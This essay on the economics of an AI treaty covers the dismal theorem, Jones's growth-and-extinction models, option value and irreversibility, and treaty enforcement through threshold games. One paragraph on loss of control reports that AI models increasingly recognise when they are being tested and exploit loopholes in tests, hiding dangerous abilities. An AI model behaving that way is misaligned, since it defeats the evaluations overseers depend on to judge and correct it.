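The climate economist William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem's conditions don't hold in many uncertain situations. He developed the criticism in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). Fat tails alone don't produce an infinite result. If the probability density of very low consumption, c, is proportional to c^k, the expected value of an extra unit of consumption is infinite only when risk aversion is at least k + 1. Nordhaus studied falls in output across 188 countries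 between 1950 and 2007 and used a k of about 3 as an illustration. Risk aversion would then have to be at least about 4 for the expected value to be infinite, whereas Weitzman thought 2 was plausible.

Nordhaus also objected to treating zero consumption as infinitely bad. Under Weitzman's original assumption, the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were one in 10²⁰. The theorem also does not compare policies. If no policy can prevent the very worst outcomes, those outcomes may not affect which policy is best.

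Weitzman had already answered the objection about infinity in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). Capping the loss is easy, he wrote, but the conclusion then depends heavily on where and how one sets the cap. *Testing the dismal theorem* later examined whether three widely used climate models have tails fat enough to support the theorem. Two did not, while the third did at low discount rates.

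Weitzman's point about ignorance applies to AI at least as well as to the climate, because there are no observations of how advanced AI affects a civilisation. The infinite loss does not carry over. As Phillips-Robins notes, human extinction sets a lower bound on utility, and people don't treat even their own deaths as infinitely bad. (Outcomes worse than extinction would lower the bound, though not necessarily to infinity.)

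But Weitzman's warning about the cap does apply here. Scoring the catastrophe in the worked choice at −10,000 instead of −1,000 lowers the break-even chance from 5.5 to 0.6 per cent, and scoring it at −100,000 lowers it to 0.06 per cent. Someone who counts all the future generations that extinction would prevent could easily defend a number that large.

The possible gains from AI are also extreme. If the catastrophe is scored at −100,000 and benign AI at 10,000, the break-even chance rises again to about 9 per cent. Climate change has no comparable upside, so looking only at the worst outcomes is more misleading for AI than it was for the climate. Nordhaus's point about policies also matters, because a treaty deserves credit only for the catastrophic risk it would remove. If secret development left most of that risk in place, even a very large possible loss would do little to justify the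 treaty.

Weitzman later wrote that the theorem was mainly valuable as a "warning flag" to take extreme damages seriously. That also seems the right way to use the theorem for AI.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which a journal published in 2024, asked how great a risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster growth. In the simplest version of his model, AI makes consumption grow at 10 per cent a year but carries a chance δ of killing everyone for each year of use. Continuing is worthwhile only while

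δ × v(c) ≤ g,

where g is the growth rate and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For the average American, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6. If the risk is above roughly 1.7 per cent a year, people should stop using AI immediately.

Below that level, the answer depends on γ, the curvature of the utility function, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, multiplying consumption by ten brings the same gain in utility however rich people already are. At an extinction risk of 1 per cent a year, people should then use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one in three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with 57 per cent more consumption and a 4 per cent chance of extinction.

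In a richer version of the model, the extinction risk occurs once, when people adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. A planner compares the total discounted welfare of everyone alive with and without AI. The table shows the highest extinction risk the planner should accept.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
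|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2, even infinite wealth justifies a risk of only 7.1 per cent, because utility has an upper limit. Utility follows the earlier formula, −1/c plus a constant (here 7), so life is worth 6 today and can never be worth more than 7. If consumption would otherwise stay the same, the highest acceptable risk would be one in seven. Ordinary growth would deliver part of the gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk.

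Longer lives change the result because this ceiling doesn't apply to them. Jones (2025) says in a set of slides that each person dies either from cancer or from AI, and only the total risk matters. Halving the death rate therefore makes a risk of more than 25 per cent acceptable even to a planner with a γ of 3. If the planner gives more weight to the future, the acceptable risk falls towards zero when AI offers only wealth, but it can rise above 90 per cent when AI also halves the death rate, because future generations would live longer too.

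These results help explain why people disagree about a treaty. The 5 per cent median in the survey of AI researchers is almost exactly the limit for a γ of 2 if AI brings only faster growth, but far below it if AI also halves the death rate. Because poorer people gain more from extra consumption, a treaty written mainly by rich countries could be too cautious for poorer ones.

The model has important limits. *The Economics of p(doom)* calls the use of this kind of utility function for existential risk largely "uncharted territory". Jones treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, and notes that many people think extinction is worse. He also leaves out making AI safer or waiting until it is. *'The AI Dilemma': An Extension for EAs*, an online article, added pauses to the model, and in its corrected results from August 2025,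 a pause is best in some cases.

Jones estimates how much to spend on AI safety in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person. In his main example, AI has a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction after a decade, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. The best policy in this example is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP a year on reducing the risk, even if the calculation gives no weight to future generations.

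Jones chose those inputs for illustration, so he also ran 10 million simulations with different ones. The average recommendation was 8.1 per cent of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, usually because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. The same reasoning applies to a treaty's economic cost. A treaty that halved a 1 per cent risk would be worth roughly $50,000 per American, or about 6 per cent of output a year for ten years. If it removed only a twentieth of the risk, it would be worth a tenth as much. A persuasive estimate of the danger is therefore not enough without evidence that the treaty would work.

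### The case for cost-benefit analysis

In his essay for the Institute for Law & AI, Phillips-Robins argues that governments should use numbers like these instead of the precautionary principle. He was writing about US agencies, but most of his argument would apply to a treaty. He thinks deep uncertainty is an incoherent idea in practical policymaking, because officials have to choose, even if they choose to do nothing, and every choice is a bet that its benefits will exceed its costs. If their probability estimates are poor, they should try to improve them.

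He also argues that maximin gives officials too little guidance. No policy can eliminate the possibility of a terrible pandemic, for example, so officials can't use the rule to decide which precautions to take or how much to spend on them. Limiting precaution to plausible threats doesn't help, in his view, because anyone who has the probabilities needed to set a threshold might as well do the whole calculation.

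The argument that every choice is a bet proves less than he suggests. A government that signs the draft treaty acts as if the chance of danger is above 5.5 per cent only if it follows expected value. If it squares probabilities, it acts as if the chance is above 2.8 per cent, and if it follows maximin, its choice does not depend on the chance. Having to decide also gives no one evidence about how likely the danger is. Phillips-Robins is more convincing about thresholds, because every rule considered here except maximin requires at least a rough judgement of which probabilities are plausible.

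Phillips-Robins also does not want officials to trust the numbers blindly. If extinction is bad enough, a tiny chance of preventing it can outweigh any ordinary benefit. Some scientists once suggested that particle accelerators might create a strange form of matter that would destroy the Earth, and a naive calculation could have justified banning them for that reason. He therefore wants agencies to give a plausible argument in words whenever their case depends on a very small chance of an enormous loss. He adds that an extraordinary claim about a policy's benefits should make people more suspicious of the estimate.

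Supporters of AI regulation can respond that international law does not require cost-benefit analysis. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* points out that the Rio Declaration and the UN climate convention refer instead to cost-effective measures. Cost-effectiveness analysis means finding the cheapest way to reach a given goal, while cost-benefit analysis also means judging whether the goal is worth its cost. Negotiators could agree to keep the risk from AI below some level and then choose the least expensive treaty that did so. But they would still need a reason for choosing that level, and comparing costs and benefits is an obvious way to find one.

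Cost-benefit reasoning can support either side. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* quotes the law professor John McGinnis, who uses it to argue that there is "an overwhelming case" against current regulation of AI for existential risks, because it would impede extraordinary benefits. Jones uses it to justify spending more on AI safety than most countries spend on defence. Calculations at least make such disagreements easier to examine. The legal scholar Richard Posner estimated the cost of extinction at no less than $600 trillion. On that figure, a treaty that cost the world $10 trillion would have to reduce the chance of extinction by about 1.7 percentage points to be worthwhile. An opponent could dispute the cost, the value placed on humanity's survival or the claim that a treaty would reduce the risk by that much.

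## Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

The decision rules discussed so far compare limiting AI with never limiting it. A government can also leave AI alone for now and decide again when it knows more. If its advisers might agree in three years about the danger, someone who wants a treaty today has to explain why three years is too long to wait.

### What an open choice is worth

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) asked when a country should develop wilderness that it could never restore and whose value it does not yet know. Suppose a dam would be worth 10, and the valley it would flood will turn out to be worth either nothing or 18, with equal chances. If the country had to make a final choice now, it should build, because the valley is worth only 9 on average. If it will learn the valley's true value next year, it can wait and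 build only if the valley proves worthless. It would then get either 10 or 18, with equal chances, or 14 on average. Keeping the choice open is therefore worth 4, and the country should wait unless it would lose more than that by delaying a year. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

This extra worth is called option value. Economists often call it "quasi-option value" to distinguish it from an older idea, also called option value, which unlike this one depends on people disliking risk. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, notes in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. The country could build now and correct the mistake later if it were able to restore the valley, and it gains nothing by waiting if it will never learn what the valley is worth.

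This reasoning usually favours acting early on pollution, because a country that cuts pollution can start polluting again if the harm turns out to be small, but it can't bring back an ecosystem it has destroyed. Supporters of an AI treaty can similarly argue that people could still build superintelligence in 2040 if they hold off now, whereas nobody could undo an extinction.

### Policies can be irreversible too

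The asymmetry is weaker than it looks, because some of a policy's costs are also permanent. The OECD mentions "dedicated" investments, meaning equipment with a single use, such as a fishing fleet. The economist Charles Kolstad's *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (1996) examines both kinds of irreversibility for pollutants that accumulate. The persistence of greenhouse gases in the air is a reason to cut emissions early, but money spent on equipment for cutting them can't be recovered, which is a reason to learn first whether the equipment is needed.

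People who emit too much of a long-lived pollutant in one decade can make up for it by emitting less in the next, unless the damage is so bad that they would then want to emit less than zero. Persistence alone therefore does not make emissions irreversible in the relevant sense. Similarly, a reckless year of AI development is irreversible in that sense only if greater caution afterwards could not make up for it.

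An AI treaty would also do some permanent harm. Patients would miss cures that it delayed, research teams would break up, and companies would cancel factories. The limits might also be hard to lift, because inspectors' jobs would depend on them and a country that gained from them might refuse to loosen them.

In *Precautionary principle*, the economists Christian Gollier and Nicolas Treich list three effects that might justify precaution: irreversibility, ambiguity aversion and what they call the precautionary effect. Under the last, people who face an uncertain future may want to sacrifice more for it now, much as they save for a rainy day. Gollier and Treich also warn that interested parties can exploit a lack of evidence, for instance to protect domestic industries. A country whose AI laboratories had fallen behind would have an obvious motive to call for a worldwide cap.

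Expecting to learn more favours early action only in some cases. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, modelled people using a good that might cause damage later, while science gradually reveals how much. The prospect of better science leads them to cut back earlier only if their prudence, which measures how strongly uncertainty about the future makes them save, is more than twice their risk aversion. With the kind of utility function that Weitzman and Jones used, prudence is (γ + 1)/c and risk aversion is γ/c, so the condition holds only if γ is below 1. At a γ of 2, a common estimate, people who expect to be well informed later should cut back less now, because they will be better able to cope. Irreversibility favours cutting back earlier, and which effect is larger depends on the case. Gollier and Treich (2012), in *Option Value and Precaution*,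 therefore conclude that the option-value argument for precaution has "a weak economic basis".

### The worked choice with time to learn

A numerical example makes the two irreversibilities easier to compare. It uses the original worked choice, without the possible war, and assumes a 10 per cent chance that AI is dangerous. There are now two periods, and everyone learns between them whether AI is dangerous. If the government waits and AI proves dangerous, there is a chance h that the catastrophe has already become unavoidable. Otherwise, the government can still impose a limit.

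| Policy | AI is benign (90%) | AI is dangerous (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never limit | 100 | −1,000 | −10 |
| Wait, then decide | 100 | 30, or −1,000 if it is too late | 93 − 103h |
| Limit permanently | 40 | 30 | 39 |
| Limit now, lift if benign | 80 | 30 | 75 |

Someone who ignored the chance to learn more by waiting would compare −10 with 39 and choose the permanent limit. But waiting is worth 93 if h is zero, and the permanent limit is better only if h is above about 52 per cent. Supporters of the permanent limit therefore have to show that a dangerous AI would more likely than not doom everyone before anyone could respond.

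The last row shows a limit that the parties lift once they know AI is benign. Its value in that case is 80 instead of 100, because the benefits come late. This limit beats waiting if h is above about 17 per cent, so a reversible treaty is much easier to justify than a permanent one. The two limits protect equally well against the bad outcome. The difference between 75 and 39 comes entirely from the good outcome, where the reversible limit eventually gives people most of the benefits of AI.

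The thresholds also depend on how likely danger is in the first place:

| Chance that AI is dangerous | Liftable limit is better than waiting if h exceeds | Permanent limit is better than waiting if h exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95% | Never better |
| 5% | 37% | Never better |
| 10% | 17% | 52% |
| 20% | 8% | 23% |

At 5 per cent, the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, no value of h could justify a permanent limit, but one that could later be lifted could still be worthwhile.

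The example generously assumes that people can learn the truth while the limit is in force. But a cap on training compute stops developers from building the models whose safety is in question. Suppose research under the cap has only an even chance of showing that a benign AI is benign, and the cap otherwise stays forever. The liftable limit is then worth 57 instead of 75, and h has to be above 35 per cent. If nothing can be learned under the cap, the liftable limit is worth no more than a permanent one.

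People might also learn the wrong thing. If AI is dangerous but passes its tests, the parties lift the limit and the catastrophe happens anyway. Each percentage point of chance that a dangerous AI would pass raises the required h by one point, so a 20 per cent chance of a false all-clear moves the threshold from 17 to 37 per cent. (This assumes that a government that waited would not be fooled. If it would be fooled just as often, the errors hurt both policies and the threshold moves much less.)

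### Too early or too late

Deciding when to regulate a technology was difficult before AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge observed that people can easily change a technology when it is young, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is so entrenched that changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma. He recommended favouring decisions that are easy to correct, which is close to what the worked choice suggests.

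Winter and Bullock describe a similar dilemma for AI. Governments may stifle innovation or lock in bad rules if they act too early, but they may lose their chance to act if they wait too long. Winter and Bullock point out that earlier technologies often took decades to get from breakthrough to widespread use, whereas AI's advances come within months. They propose that governments now build the capacity to act, without yet deciding how to use it.

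*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the problem policymakers face because AI's abilities grow quickly while evidence about its risks "is slow to emerge and difficult to assess". Policymakers who act early can entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data can leave society exposed. The report grew out of the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and more than 100 experts worked on it, with advice from nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. It makes no policy recommendations, so both supporters and opponents of a treaty can quote it.

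The evidence dilemma differs from Collingridge's because late action may not work at all. Collingridge worried that late control would be expensive, but still possible. After an AI catastrophe, people may be unable to repair the damage, however much they spend, and a government that had counted on acting late would then have no remedy.

The report's history shows how hard it is to keep evidence about AI current. By October 2025, its leaders had begun publishing interim updates because, they wrote in Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, the field was moving "far too fast" for an annual report. The 2026 edition, which covers evidence published before December 2025, reported that AI agents could reliably finish programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Newer models can now finish much longer tasks.

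### Where the knowledge comes from

Whether waiting helps depends on how people learn whether a technology is harmful. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that people learn this simply as time passes. In their model, every sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. If the new technology is harmful, a disaster eventually reveals this, and some sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. The longer people go without a disaster, the more confident they become that the technology is safe.

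A sector should switch when its yearly gain is greater than

μ × λ × η × (loss if it is stuck when disaster strikes),

where μ is the current belief that the technology is harmful, λ is the yearly rate at which a harmful technology reveals itself, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. In their numerical example, these start at 20 per cent, 5 per cent and 50 per cent, which multiply to half a per cent a year. After 20 years without a disaster, μ has fallen from 20 to about 8 per cent. Sectors where the possible damage is small switch first, and the rest follow at an increasing pace.

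With these numbers, full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth and almost 60 if it adds 1.8. The better technology spreads more slowly partly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology also does more damage when people misuse it. Faster growth also makes a delay matter less, because most of the benefits lie in the distant future. If the possible damage is small compared with what the technology produces, faster growth instead favours faster adoption.

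The figure of 40 years is a poor guide to how long an AI treaty should last. Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution about their conclusions, and the disasters they model, such as disinformation, mass unemployment and cyberattacks, are ones after which the economy carries on. They also have to assume that growth stays below the discount rate of 4 per cent, which rules out the 10 per cent growth that Jones considered. The model is more useful for what it suggests about the form of a limit. Companies pay for only part of the harm they might do, so they adopt the technology too quickly. One remedy is to let low-risk sectors use it freely and make high-risk sectors wait until it has proved fairly safe. This is a liftable limit on the uses of AI rather than on its training.

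Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that the case for delay depends on how people learn about AI's harms. He calls Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption "lab learning". But if harms show up only when people use AI in the real world, a slow rollout also slows learning. In his two-period model, wider adoption in the first period makes people more likely to discover any harm before the second.

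Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if it is harmful, damage of 5, and the second period counts for 0.9 times as much as the first. If society can't learn whether AI is harmful by using it, it should reject AI when the chance of harm is above 20 per cent. If it can learn this way and easily reverse course, it should try AI even when the chance is as high as 32 per cent, because it risks one bad period to find out whether later ones will be good. But if it can't reverse course, it should adopt AI fully only when the chance is below about 12 per cent, and at 20 per cent it should adopt it halfway.

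Gans compares the effects of learning as follows. An optimist here is someone who thinks AI's benefits exceed its harms on average.

| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by use | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down, pessimists may speed up |
| Learning in the lab | No effect | Optimists slow down, pessimists unaffected |

Gans is mainly interested in familiar kinds of harm, such as lost jobs and misinformation, and he is probably right that people learn more about these from use than from testing. A laboratory test can't easily show how millions of students will respond to a chatbot. In another paper, he finds that tools applied after the fact, especially liability, outperform advance restrictions in many situations. Neither argument extends to extinction, because nobody would survive to learn from the disaster or to sue.

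People can also learn from using AI without deploying it widely. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) considers something like beta testing, in which a developer tries out software before its general release. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which is about businesses adopting AI, notes that a firm that waits learns what the technology can do in general, while a firm that runs a pilot also learns how to use it in its own business, at limited cost. The paper also warns, drawing on the management literature, that a delayed decision counts as an option only if the downside is bounded and there is a real decision left to make later. A government that lets frontier AI develop freely while it waits cannot be sure that either condition holds.

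A small version of the pilot approach has already happened in the United States. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, report that OpenAI at first offered its GPT-5.6 model only to "trusted partners", because the US government had asked for time to assess the model's capabilities. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July. This shows that authorities can restrict a model, study it and then lift the restriction. Lifting this restriction was much easier than lifting a treaty limit would be, because it involved only one government and one company, and the model already existed.

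A cap on training compute would prevent this kind of learning about models above the cap. Researchers could study smaller models and hope the results carried over to larger ones. That might work for some dangers, such as a model helping with weapons, but is less promising for dangers that appear only when a system is more capable than the people checking it. Bostrom's preference for a late pause comes from the same worry.

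*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) offers a way to think about when a pause should start. A short pause is worth

m × A − w,

where m is how much safety knowledge it produces, A is the danger still ahead that the knowledge could reduce, and w is the cost of pausing. As AI advances, m may rise because researchers have more revealing systems to study, but A falls because some of the danger has already been run. Suppose a month's pause would remove 1 per cent of the remaining danger today and 3 per cent in two years. If the chance of catastrophe still ahead is 10 per cent now and would be 5 per cent by then, the later pause removes 0.15 percentage points of risk and the earlier one removes 0.10. If only 2 per cent would remain, the later pause removes just 0.06. Waiting for better research is a good idea only if most of the danger also waits.

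### Would a warning come in time?

The clearest irreversible step in AI today is releasing a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Bengio and colleagues note that developers cannot recall open-weight models once they release them. Users can also remove the safeguards more easily and run the models where nobody is monitoring them. A company that keeps the weights private can withdraw a model that proves dangerous, provided nobody has stolen the weights and the model has not escaped the company's control.

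The value of h therefore varies widely between dangers. If a developer releases the weights of a model that can guide a novice through making a deadly virus, the danger becomes permanent on the day of release, even if no one notices for a year. In that case, h could easily exceed 17 per cent. But a limit on releasing weights would address this danger and cost much less than a limit on training. With closed models, a minor attack or a near miss might well alert governments in time to respond before a major attack.

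Loss of control is harder to judge. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February that current systems lacked the capabilities for it, which suggests there was still time. They also reported that models had become more likely to recognise when they were being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. The unintended actions that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed later in the year were warnings of a sort, and both companies responded to them. A more capable system might give no warning, or one that people misread. The same problem undermines the liftable limit, because the parties would have to rely on similar tests to decide when to lift it.

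Faster AI progress brings evidence sooner but leaves less time to act on a warning. Negotiating and ratifying a treaty would use up some of that time. In the worked choice, the government can impose a limit as soon as it learns the truth, but real governments would have to agree on one first. The relevant h is therefore the chance that catastrophe becomes unavoidable before a limit is in force.

Suppose that, if AI is dangerous, each year without a limit carries a 10 per cent chance of making catastrophe unavoidable, and that governments will learn whether it is dangerous after two years. If they could then impose a limit immediately, h would be 19 per cent, barely above the threshold for a liftable limit. If they needed three more years to agree on a treaty, h would be 41 per cent. If they needed ten, it would be 72 per cent, high enough to justify even a permanent limit today, if one were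 available.

A government that wants a limit now faces the same three years of talks as one that waits, but it can start those talks now. If governments begin negotiating today but bring the treaty into force only if AI proves dangerous, the delay is three years instead of five, and h falls from 41 to 27 per cent. With the numbers in the worked choice, that raises the value of waiting from 51 to 65, without giving up anything if AI proves benign. So even someone who thinks it is too early to limit AI has a good reason to want most of the treaty written in advance.

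## Whether a treaty can hold states to their promises

Writing a treaty in advance helps only if states comply with it once it is in force. In the worked example so far, one government decides for the whole world, but in reality no government controls what the others do.

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe if nobody limits AI. Limiting it everywhere is then worth 38 on average, and not limiting it anywhere is worth −120. But if one government limits AI at home while the others carry on, it might lower the chance of catastrophe only to 18 per cent. That government would get 40 if catastrophe is avoided and −1,000 if it isn't, or about −147 on average, which is worse than the −120 it would get if nobody limited AI. Acting alone would be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance to about 15 per cent or less. So none of the governments would go first, even if they all agreed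 about the danger and wanted the same precautions.

### Dilemmas and coordination games

Game theorists call this kind of problem a prisoners' dilemma. In the table below, two states, A and B, each choose to restrain their AI development or to race. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's, on a smaller scale than in the worked choice.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
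| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

State A gets 1 more by racing than by restraining, whatever state B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both restrained. Promising to restrain doesn't help, because each side gains by breaking the promise.

Now suppose that if either state races, it is certain to cause a catastrophe that costs both of them 10.

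| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | −10, −6 |
| A races | −6, −10 | −9, −9 |

If B restrains, A should restrain too, because 3 is better than −6. If B races, A may as well race. This is a coordination game with two stable outcomes, a good one in which both restrain and a bad one in which both race. A treaty can work because it only has to convince each side that the other will restrain. With these payoffs, A needs to be just 10 per cent confident of that, because if B races, both are ruined anyway and A loses little more by restraining.

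The second game depends on the assumption that one state's racing is enough to cause the catastrophe. If B holds back and A's racing adds only 5 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, A loses 0.5 on average from the added risk but still gains 1 from racing. The dilemma returns unless A's racing adds at least 10 points.

### Small treaties and shallow ones

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett concluded that when many countries share a resource, a treaty they would keep without being forced to can achieve little. In a report for the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, he calls self-enforcement "a severe constraint". No agreement holds in a simple prisoners' dilemma, and the results are only a little better in a richer model.

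A version of the richer model has 20 identical countries that each decide how much pollution to cut. Every unit cut is worth 1 to every country, and cutting q units costs a country q²/2. A country acting alone cuts one unit, because further cuts would cost it more than it gained. If all 20 do this, each gets a net benefit of 19.5. If they all do what is best for the group, each cuts 20 units and gets a net benefit of 200.

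Suppose some states form a treaty and make whatever cuts are best for the members as a group. If one leaves, the rest adjust their cuts to suit the smaller group.

| Members of the treaty | Payoff to each member | Payoff to a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 19.5 |
| 3 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| 4 | 24 | 25.5 |
| 20 | 200 | 361.5 |

The largest treaty that lasts has three members, because with four or more, each would rather leave and benefit from the others' cuts. It achieves about 3 per cent of what full cooperation would. Countries can also write a treaty that nearly all of them join, but only if it requires little more than they would have done anyway.

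Barrett's *A Theory of International Co-operation* finds that the number of countries that can sustain cooperation through a treaty depends on the problem, and ranges from fewer than three to all 200 or so. But treaties can sustain cooperation among all of them only when the gains from it are small. Self-enforcing treaties therefore tend to have few members or demand little of them in the cases where a large and demanding treaty would do the most good.

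This is less discouraging for AI than for the climate, because very few countries can currently train frontier AI systems. If the model has only two countries, each gets 2 when both cooperate. If one openly leaves, the other stops making the extra cuts and both get 1.5, so neither wants to leave. But a country that cheats undetected gets 2.5. An AI treaty between the United States and China could therefore be self-enforcing if each can detect the other's cheating. It would become harder to sustain as more countries learned to train frontier systems.

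### When the catastrophe enforces the treaty

Those models assume that damage rises gradually. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) adds a threshold, so that a catastrophe happens unless the countries' emissions cuts reach a certain total.

Suppose the 20 countries must together cut 600 units to avoid the catastrophe, or 30 each. Each then gets 150. A country that goes back to cutting one unit while the others still cut 30 gets 570.5, minus its loss from the catastrophe. If that loss would be more than 420.5, each country will keep its promise as long as the others do. In Barrett's words, "nature herself enforces an agreement". If the loss would be between 50 and 420.5, the countries would still be better off avoiding the catastrophe together, but each would gain by leaving the cuts to the others.

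A treaty can also make leaving unattractive. Barrett uses an earlier experiment as an example. Six players had €40 each, and if the group gave less than €120 in total, each player had a 90 per cent chance of losing whatever they had left. Half of the ten groups failed, almost certainly because the players could not communicate. With a treaty, each player would give €20 and keep €20. If one player dropped out, the other five could give a total of €84. The dropout would then have to pay the missing €36 or face a 90 per cent chance of losing all €40. Either choice would leave the dropout with €4 on average, compared with €20 under the treaty.

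In this model, uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be makes little difference, as long as it is bad enough on average. Uncertainty about where the threshold lies weakens a treaty much more, because a country that falls short then makes the catastrophe only slightly more likely instead of certain, so countries are again tempted to cheat. Whether the uncertainty has thin or fat tails hardly matters. Barrett notes that if a catastrophe were infinitely bad, as in Weitzman's theorem, every country should do everything it could on its own, and nobody would need a treaty.

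### Testing the theory with poker chips

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, in groups of ten. Each student was given €11 to buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group contributed too few chips, each member lost €15. Each student also received a separate €20 so that nobody would lose their own money.

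The students first proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, knowing that neither was binding. They then contributed in secret. In the basic version, they knew that they needed 150 chips and would lose €15 if they fell short. In the other versions, a spinning wheel set the loss, the threshold or both after they had contributed.

| What the wheel decided | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Average chips per group | Players who gave less than they pledged |
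|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 151 | 2% |
| The loss (€10–20) | 10 of 10 | 156 | 2% |
| The threshold (100–200 chips) | 0 of 10 | 77 | 82% |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 80 | 75% |

Each of the two failures in the first row happened because one person gave much less than promised. In the last two rows, 16 of the 20 groups contributed too few chips to have any chance of success, and the best of the remaining four had a 20 per cent chance.

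The students' incentives explain most of the difference. When the threshold is 150 and everyone else contributes 15 chips, a player who holds back five expensive chips saves €5 but loses more than €15. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip above 100 cuts the chance of losing €15 by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. Including the €0.05 payment, a player gets back only €0.20 for each €1 chip, although the group gets €2.

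The students who faced an unknown threshold also proposed higher targets than the others and pledged slightly more, but then gave about half as much. In a follow-up questionnaire, players said they had used their proposals to encourage other people to give. Governments that announce ambitious AI limits may have the same motive.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then tested how precisely the players had to know the threshold to cooperate. If the threshold could lie anywhere within a range of W chips, an expensive chip returns 15/W + 0.05 euros to its buyer. That covers the €1 price only when W is below about 15.8. The theory therefore predicts that groups will cooperate when the range is 10 chips wide and fail to cooperate when it is 20.

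| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row each had at least a 30 per cent chance of success. In the third and fourth rows, every group met with catastrophe. (The results for 150 and for 100–200 match those of the 2012 experiment so closely that they probably come from the same groups, so they shouldn't count as a replication.)

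Warning people about an uncertain threshold is still better than not mentioning one. In *Negotiating to Avoid "Gradual" versus "Dangerous" Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), groups that faced a threshold somewhere between 100 and 200 chips contributed 77 on average, compared with 49 for groups that faced no threshold. The extra contributions reduced the gradual damage but were far too small to prevent the catastrophe.

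### Unknown odds and early warnings

In those experiments, the players knew the odds. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2011) also studied thresholds with unknown odds, which is closer to deep uncertainty. They put 300 players in groups of six and gave each player €40. In each of ten rounds, players could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, and they lost 90 per cent of their remaining money if the fund fell short of the threshold.

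When the players knew that the threshold was €120, all ten groups reached it. In two other versions, the threshold could be anything from €0 to €240 with known odds, and two groups in ten gave at least €120 in each. In the last two versions, even the experimenters did not know the odds. One group in ten gave €120 in one of these versions, and none did in the other.

When the odds were unknown, a group's first-round contributions strongly predicted how it would end. One group gave €6 in the first round and only €26 in total, while another gave €14 and finished with €118. Groups also did better when their members shared the cost equally. This is a reason for the leading AI powers to take some visible first steps together, though the groups that started well may just have been more cooperative throughout.

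If uncertainty about the threshold is the problem, better science might help. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports a similar game with 240 people in Australia. Halfway through, some groups unexpectedly learned that the threshold lay in a narrower range than they had thought.

| What players knew about the threshold | Groups that gave at least $120 | Average chance of avoiding catastrophe |
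|---|---|---|
| $120 | 90% | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | 30% | 42% |
| $0–240, then $84–156 | 40% | 38% |
| $0–240, then $108–132 | 70% | 61% |

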